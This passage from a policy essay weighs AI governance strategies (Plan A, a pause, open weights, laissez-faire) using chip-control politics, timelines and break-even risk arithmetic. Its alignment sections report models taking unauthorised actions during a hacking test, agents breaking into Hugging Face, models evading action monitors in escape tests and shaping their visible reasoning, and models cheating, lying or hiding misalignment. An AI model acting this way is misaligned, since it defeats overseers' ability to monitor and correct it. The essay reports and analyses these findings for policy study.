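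The "Critical" threshold still did some good in 2026. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached it for hacking, and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. It later required its strictest security for work on Astra. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI also began rewriting the framework, which dated largely from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. The changes so far look stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. But a company that can rewrite a rule when a model gets close to it can also loosen that rule.

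The law limits this freedom only partly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties in California and the European Union, covers the models OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. The prototype that helped break into Hugging Face was an internal model.

### Who controls the chips

A pause would need officials who track AI chips even against the manufacturer's wishes. In the United States, much of this work would probably fall to the Commerce Department, which already runs the export controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the department's recent record.

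After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 225,000 for Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the approved chips probably have more computing power in total than the covert project in *AI 2040*, which has 500,000 H100-equivalents. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

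The department's handling of a suspected smuggler is more worrying. According to The New York Times, its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In November Huang resigned amid a scandal over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump personally lobbied the directors.

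Publicity seems to have made a difference. Within four weeks of the first newspaper report about the executive, the department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in other countries and put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. This is encouraging for strict openness, since officials acted once outsiders had exposed the problem, but less so for a pause, which would need the same officials to pursue violations that no newspaper had reported.

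### Congress after the elections

In the elections of 3 November 2026 the Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The new Congress meets in January, but Trump, who has dismissed new guardrails, can veto its bills until 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

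The bill that seems closest to advancing would do much less than a pause. Politico reported that Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents, along with disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. The revised bill would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. States may act sooner, since Democrats also took full control of six more of them.

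Congress has few means of its own for judging an AI accident. A new cross-party caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen House members, plans to respond to incidents by calling on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. That is better than nothing, but the industry contacts may work for the company that had the accident.

The executive branch started its own reviews of new models in 2026 without settling how they would work. In early August companies still didn't know how long a review would take, who would see their models or what the government hoped to learn, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Testing can also cause accidents. One of the incidents behind Anthropic's August pause happened during a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5 saw evidence that it was connected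 to the live internet but kept assuming that it was in a simulation, and took unauthorised actions.

Official testers therefore need secure facilities as well as expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR to review their incidents, but METR's exercises inside companies have relied on one or two people at a time. MIRI's draft treaty would need inspectors for every cluster of more than 16 H100s in every member country.

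### Borrowing the other country's strengths

Friedman argues that each government is good at particular tasks and doesn't become competent at others just because it is frightened. China can finance infrastructure, allocate land and power, and direct companies, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of work linked to its military. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise, but it is much less able to direct companies quickly. Plan A depends on the United States suddenly commanding its industry as China does, and on China opening its records to inspection as an American agency might.

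Publishing the research so that outsiders can analyse it would reduce how much technical knowledge an agency needs, but it wouldn't give the agency legal authority or make companies accept its decisions. According to Friedman, Plan A's own supporters estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, which is equivalent to about 6% a year.

In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project points out that the US president can already take control of a company under the Defense Production Act or block its models with export controls. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic switch off two models shows that Washington can act within hours. But Friedman doubts that it can run a system of permits and inspections for ten years, and an unexplained order that officials lifted after 18 days does little to settle that. The project says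 less about China. Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, mocked the idea that the Chinese public would see what its regulators were doing and why, and the project's researchers answered only that China would want a deal because the race is going badly for it.

The same objection applies to the other strategies. MIRI's pause would require the Chinese government to declare its military computers truthfully, and mandatory open weights would require it to release models that its army might want to keep secret. Laissez-faire has the fewest such requirements, although a country with weak courts would struggle to make companies pay for the harm they cause.

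Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. In *AI 2040*, the international deal comes first, but the AI Futures Project has since moved some way towards Friedman's approach, writing that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation.

### Forecasts and wishes

Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts of *AI 2040*, calls the scenario an optimistic forecast. In his essay "Selective Optimism", he argues that readers can't tell which steps the scenario's writers want, which they expect, and which they dislike but included for realism. His main example is the ending, in which alignment becomes a science in 2038 and AI systems take over the most important decisions in 2040. Ngo would want a far slower handover, because most people couldn't understand and consent to one in two years. thezvi reports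 that the scenario's writers would also prefer a slower one, which lends some support to Ngo's complaint.

The same confusion affects how the scenario portrays the plan's institutions. Governments jointly pause AI at a sensible moment and ban the right kinds of research. 1a3orn asks whether this is a prediction that a body dominated by powerful states would decide wisely or just a hope that it would. An appendix to *AI 2040* on how the plan could fail describes regulators who defer too much to companies and officials who underestimate a risk because they want to succeed. In the main story, though, officials mostly resist these temptations.

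The project's researchers say they wish they had separated description from recommendation better, and point to a supplement on the plan's assumptions. They defend the format on the grounds that writing a detailed scenario repeatedly forced them to drop ideas that sounded good but contradicted something else in the plan, whereas someone writing a typical policy paper can avoid saying anything definite about the future. Ngo suggests removing the dates for events after the deal begins. thezvi replies that critics would then have complained first about the lack of dates.

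A plan can be good even if the scenario describing it is unlikely. A scenario with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has an 11% chance of happening as written. Individual contributors to *AI 2040* gave Plan A a 3% to 15% chance. For policy, it matters more whether the plan still helps after two or three steps have gone wrong.

Scott Alexander defends Plan A by saying it is meant as a minimum standard for other proposals. In Astral Codex Ten, he suggests that people who hear a politician propose a data-centre ban or looser safety rules should ask what the proposal would lead to, and whether that is as good as Plan A. It is fair to ask this of laissez-faire, whose supporters rarely describe year by year how executives, judges and insurers would get the world safely past superintelligence. Their optimism is at least as selective as Plan A's, but harder to notice because nobody has written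 it down in as much detail. MIRI's draft treaty covers inspections in detail, but has much less on how two rival governments would keep making sensible decisions together for decades.

### The same plan without the safeguards

A participant in the discussion of 1a3orn's critique raises a more general form of the objection that governments could adopt Plan A without its privacy rules. For any Plan X that handles the dangers of AI and also spreads power, the participant argues, there is a Plan X* that is identical except that the people running it keep the power. Even competent officials are a problem, because they would be better off choosing Plan X*. The participant concludes that only a shutdown avoids the problem, since voters would otherwise have to screen every politician and policy for it.

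Any strategy, including a shutdown, could be carried out in a form that resembles the plan but defeats its purpose. Governments could halt all commercial development while exempting a secret military project. A transparency law could require companies to publish everything except what security officials chose to classify. Laissez-faire has no central authority to corrupt, but a company far enough ahead could stop selling its best model and keep it for its own use.

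Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that the argument counts against every proposed plan, and asked whether the critics had a way to stop governments from becoming authoritarian. Power can also be more or less concentrated, and it is much less dangerous when held by several governments, some of them democracies, than by one dictator.

Members of a group may also disagree about who should get the extra power. 1a3orn warns against imagining that an international institution has a single will. This is a good objection to Plan A's wise consortium, but it is also a reason to doubt that the members would move smoothly to Plan X*. For example, if European governments wanted to process state secrets on European AI, each would have a reason to make sure the others weren't reading its secrets. One commenter hopes ordinary customers could then use the same protected service, but 1a3orn doubts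 those governments would offer it to foreigners.

Krier objects that states, not commerce, caused most of the horrors of the past, and that Plan A would build the equipment states need for repression. The project's researchers answer that the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and that the plan would let the public and other countries see it too. They overstate how easily the government can look today. As another commenter noted, officials have to compel a company to hand over users' conversations, and to do so they must have good reason to suspect wrongdoing or lie about having one. Physical access to the data would remove that obstacle.

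Comparing a plan with real alternatives is the right test, but the result depends on how bad the alternatives are. thezvi, who defends much of Plan A, says that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan.

### Which plans survive bad management

Ryan Greenblatt, one of Plan A's contributors, thinks the plan would hold up fairly well even if it were carried out only partly or poorly. He expects verification and strong transparency to achieve a lot by themselves. He also expects a clumsy first version to lead to better ones.

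A simple calculation supports him on transparency. Suppose that a pause depends on 20 national inspectorates, each with a 95% chance of doing its job, and that a single failure lets someone build a superintelligence. The chance that all 20 succeed is 36%. Now suppose that a company publishes its research and 20 outside groups look through it, each with a 5% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw. The chance that at least one notices is 64%, although officials would still have to act on the finding. The figures are invented and assume that the bodies succeed or fail independently, but they show why mediocre work does more damage to a pause, which one failure can defeat, than to transparency.

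A strict pause probably suffers most from poor execution, at least if MIRI is right about the danger. Its early stages would suffer less, because even an incomplete register of chips is useful to whoever negotiates the next agreement. Open weights need little administration, but a company can't recall a dangerous model that it released after a careless test. Laissez-faire depends little on competent officials because it gives them few tasks. However, it relies on companies to follow their own safety procedures, which OpenAI failed to do in September.

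Reporting rules, outside evaluators and published research are most likely to help even when people carry them out badly. They can do harm if they create false confidence. This is the main fear of the critics who expect Amodei's approval system to give dangerous work an official endorsement. Nate Soares of MIRI has a similar fear about Plan A, because he expects people who use AI systems to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers and to continue when the honest conclusion would be to stop. He still told thezvi's readers that attempting Plan A "doesn't look completely fatal", because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down development.

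## Which strategy follows from which beliefs about the danger

Two people who agree about treaties, inspections and how AI companies behave could still choose different strategies if they disagree about how a race would end. Someone who thinks it would probably end well has little reason to risk a slowdown that might collapse, while someone who expects disaster would accept even a fragile agreement.

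### A break-even rule

Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if everyone races, and *s* the chance that a slowdown, once begun, holds. If it holds, the risk is *a*. If it collapses, the risk is *c*, which may be higher than *r* because chips and methods have piled up unused in the meantime. The total risk with a slowdown is *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *c*. As long as *c* is higher than *a*, this is below *r* only if

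*s* > (*c* − *r*) / (*c* − *a*).

With some illustrative numbers:

| | Race (*r*) | Slowdown holds (*a*) | Slowdown collapses (*c*) | *s* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low danger | 10% | 3% | 30% | 74% |
| High danger | 50% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Low danger, mild collapse | 10% | 3% | 12% | 22% |

In the first row, a slowdown that holds removes 7 percentage points of risk and one that collapses adds 20, so a slowdown is worth trying only if it is fairly likely to hold. In the second, success removes 40 points and failure adds 10. The third row starts from the same low danger as the first, but there a slowdown with a one-in-four chance of holding would be worth trying. A low estimate of the risk is therefore a reason to reject a slowdown only if one also thinks that a failed slowdown would be much worse than never having tried.

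According to Friedman, Plan A's supporters give it a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. If every impairment counts as a collapse, *s* is 52%. Plan A would raise the risk from 10% to 16% under the low-danger figures, but cut it from 50% to 34% under the high-danger figures. People who agree on how fragile the plan is could therefore reasonably reach opposite conclusions about it if they disagree about the danger.

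### When superintelligence might arrive

Forecasts shifted during 2026. The AI Futures Project started the year expecting superintelligence around 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April Kokotajlo had moved his middle estimate for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

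Forecasts shortened sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

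METR's investigation of Anthropic did the most to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues. They got a date between July and September 2027 by extending the recent trend in AI systems' research judgement, late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does, and mid-2028 from the productivity that staff report. These methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main result.

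Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) give a slower forecast in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations. They reviewed expert surveys and forecasting models, and considered whether a lack of compute, data or better algorithms might block progress. They concluded that AI could plausibly match people at most economically useful mental work between 2030 and 2040, or potentially earlier, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. But they stopped collecting sources in November 2025, a year before METR's report, so their forecast doesn't take the newest evidence into account.

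Which strategies are possible depends on when AI takes over AI research. If that happens in 2027, the monitoring equipment for Plan A might not be ready in time, and the companies or Washington would have to halt development first. Lifland and colleagues therefore want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If it is ten years away, governments would have time to test the equipment and negotiate, and a few more years of laissez-faire would do less harm. Given how much one team's forecasts moved in ten months, I would distrust any strategy that works only if superintelligence arrives late.

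### How much AI speeds up its own research

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

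From the same scores, the philosopher Toby Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast once he allows for the much bigger training run behind one of the models, Mythos, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* A much bigger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. The scores also cover only tasks that are easy to grade. Nobody outside METR can fully check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

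Something other than automated research may have started the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR accepts that a breakthrough may have started the speedup at Anthropic but doubts that one could have sustained it for a year.

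The main argument against an intelligence explosion is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Suppose researchers spend 60% of a project thinking and writing code and 40% waiting for experiments. Even if AI did all the thinking and coding instantly, the 40% would remain, so the project could go at most 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic employees who use its best internal model say it makes them about 12 times as productive. If that gain applied only to the thinking and coding, the whole project would go 2.2 times as fast, which is close to what METR found. On this view, AI's speedup of research is already near its limit.

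The employees may be overestimating their productivity, though. The 40% isn't fixed either, since better researchers choose more informative experiments and find ways to run them on fewer chips. METR looked for shortages of compute, data and ideas and found none likely to stop the acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Greenblatt, who had predicted a much smaller speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, says the report moved him a long way towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years. His colleague Buck Shlegeris puts the chance that companies build it within the next year at about one in three.

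If chips do limit progress to two or three times its old speed, companies and regulators would have months between major models to notice trouble, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology requires. Defenders would also have time to prepare for what open models could do next. A large build-up of chips under Plan A could then remove the limit that had held progress back, as Forethought's Tom Davidson fears. If chips don't limit progress much, the gaps between new models keep getting shorter, and people following a strategy that depends on learning from accidents would have very few chances to do so.

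### How hard alignment is

A common safeguard is to have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before companies release them, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this is getting more difficult. Newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the institute expected.

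The harder a model is to monitor, the harder it is for people to tell whether it is aligned, even if it may be no worse aligned than other models. This matters a great deal for Plan A, which relies mainly on other AI systems to monitor its expert-level systems and keep them safe. Plan A's supporters would have models keep writing out their reasoning, which should help as long as the written reasoning reflects how the models actually reach their decisions.

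Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, is more pessimistic about the models' aims. Christiano helped invent training on human ratings and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the odds of an AI takeover are roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

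The evidence for optimism is narrower. In an earlier report from the AI Security Institute, testers needed several hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. But the testers still got past the safeguards of every system, and the result concerns people misusing a model, not what the model itself would do. The experiment in which Claude agents outdid human researchers on a supervision problem is more relevant to alignment, though people had to write the scoring rules. According to Christiano, the agents that broke into Hugging Face followed almost the same path as a takeover attempt, but didn't see people as obstacles or try to take over completely.

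Kokotajlo argues that fixing each fault as it appears won't be enough. A misaligned model that understands its situation might hide the problem until it no longer needs to. Developers may also have to stop and start again several times between today's models and superintelligence, and those delays add up. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, he says that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, would need a few years.

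I find the pessimistic evidence stronger, because it comes from how models behave when they have some freedom, while the best optimistic evidence comes from well-defined tasks. The strategies differ mostly over how many years alignment will take, which neither kind of evidence establishes. Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the danger greatly, so he thinks pacing is enough. Plan A allows about five to ten years with expert-level AI. MIRI's researchers think the work may take decades and that AI systems can't safely do it for us, so they want a pause. If alignment turns out to be easy, AI systems will do what their owners want, and the main worry becomes who owns them. Openness then has the strongest case, at least for someone who also expects defences to keep up.

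### What waiting costs

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If a safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, delaying it would mean more people die. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, discusses a 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom that counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom concludes that they would generally benefit from a delay of at most a few years, even if the initial risk is as high as 99%. The benefit of waiting depends mainly on how quickly the risk falls during the delay.

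Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations. For them, the main risk of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy civilisation first. He uses a rate of 0.1% a year for this risk, or about 10% over a century. If safe superintelligence would end all these dangers at once, an assumption that exaggerates the harm of waiting, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than a certain threshold. That threshold is 0.75 percentage points if the aim is to benefit people alive today, and 0.1 points if the aim is humanity's survival.

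How long that goes on depends on where the risk starts and on how fast alignment research reduces it. The rates of progress here are invented:

| AI risk at the start | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Worthwhile delay for people alive today | Worthwhile delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10 years | 29 years |
| 20% | 50% | 4 years | 7 years |
| 2% | 10% | None | 7 years |

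Faster alignment research shortens the best delay because it leaves less risk to remove. If the starting risk is 2%, people who care only about those alive today shouldn't wait at all and would be right to prefer laissez-faire.

These losses also change the break-even rule. A ten-year delay at 0.75% a year adds 7.5 points. With the low-danger figures, people alive today would be slightly worse off under a slowdown than under a race (10.5% against 10%), even if the slowdown were certain to hold. With the high-danger figures, a slowdown would need a 35% chance of holding to break even, up from 20%. Plan A would still meet that threshold on its supporters' estimate.

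Some slowdowns would do more harm than others. Under Plan A, expert-level AI would be curing diseases from the mid-2030s, so patients would lose much less than under a long pause. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that progress under Plan A would still be faster than its opponents imagine it would be without a slowdown. He accepts that if AI is only going to produce a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". But other dangers could also grow during a delay, for example if more people could use existing AI to design a pathogen. Carlsmith therefore warns against refusing to resume until there is a formal proof of safety or nearly every expert agrees. MIRI's conditions for ending a pause are close to that standard, and they make sense only if the risk would still be falling appreciably after decades.

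### Building the brakes before using them

Since nobody knows which row of these tables is correct, Carlsmith argues for building the ability to slow down before deciding whether to use it. He says opponents of restraint are in effect planning for humanity to die if it needs a slowdown to survive, unless they deny that this is a realistic possibility.

The earlier figures can show how much the option could reduce the risk. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that alignment is hard, in which case the high-danger numbers apply, and that otherwise a race carries no risk. The average risk of racing is then 10%, the same as in the low-danger row, where Plan A made things worse. But if governments could recognise the hard case and slow down only then, and the slowdown had a 52% chance of holding, the total risk would fall to 6.8%. If they recognised the hard case only half the time, the total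 risk would fall to 8.4%.

The monitoring equipment would cost little compared with what it protects. Kokotajlo's team estimates the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. Carlsmith also wants governments to set safety standards for each new stage of AI, with a realistic way for developers to meet them, instead of planning for a single pause that solves everything. He is more hopeful about national rules than international ones, and thinks AI companies should have to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

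He thinks measures to slow or stop AI development carry their own risks. A body that can stop development everywhere concentrates power, and a badly designed slowdown could help authoritarian governments catch up. He also rejects the view that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign for restraint, because the time gained by a slowdown is useful mainly for that work.

Someone also has to decide when to slow or stop AI development, and hidden misalignment would make that hard. Anthropic set itself a threshold for this purpose, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours reports that the company has now told investors it has crossed that threshold and is evaluating the implications. Its plan called for much stronger security and monitoring by then but did not promise a halt. Still, the crossing suggests that a threshold may give little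 warning. Christiano would probably slow development now, to give governments and companies time to prepare ways to restrain it.

### The odds for Plan A

Plan A gives something like its proposal only a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. Plan A recommends the proposal on the grounds that the alternatives would probably be worse.

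If a full-speed race carries a 75% risk, the project's illustrative figure, then shifting one percentage point of probability from that race to Plan A lowers the total risk by 0.6 points. Working towards Plan A can therefore be worthwhile even if the plan is unlikely to happen. It could still be a mistake if it drew support away from something better, such as a shutdown that would have held. Carlsmith adds that people judge such proposals too much by current politics, and cites the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people once they took the threat seriously.

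An optimist who puts the risk of catastrophe from a race at 10% can't reject Plan A just because Kokotajlo puts its risk at 15%, since someone who thinks alignment is easy should also think Plan A is safer than he does. But the 15% depends on what happens if the deal fails. If the chance of failure is 48%, a total risk of 15% means that at most 31% of failures end in catastrophe, even if Plan A carries no risk when the deal holds. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, so he seems to expect the world after a failed Plan A to be safer than today's. That inference is uncertain, because the 48% may come from other contributors and a deal can be impaired without collapsing. Still, anyone who shares Davidson's fear of what would happen with the accumulated chips should put the risk under Plan A well above 15%.
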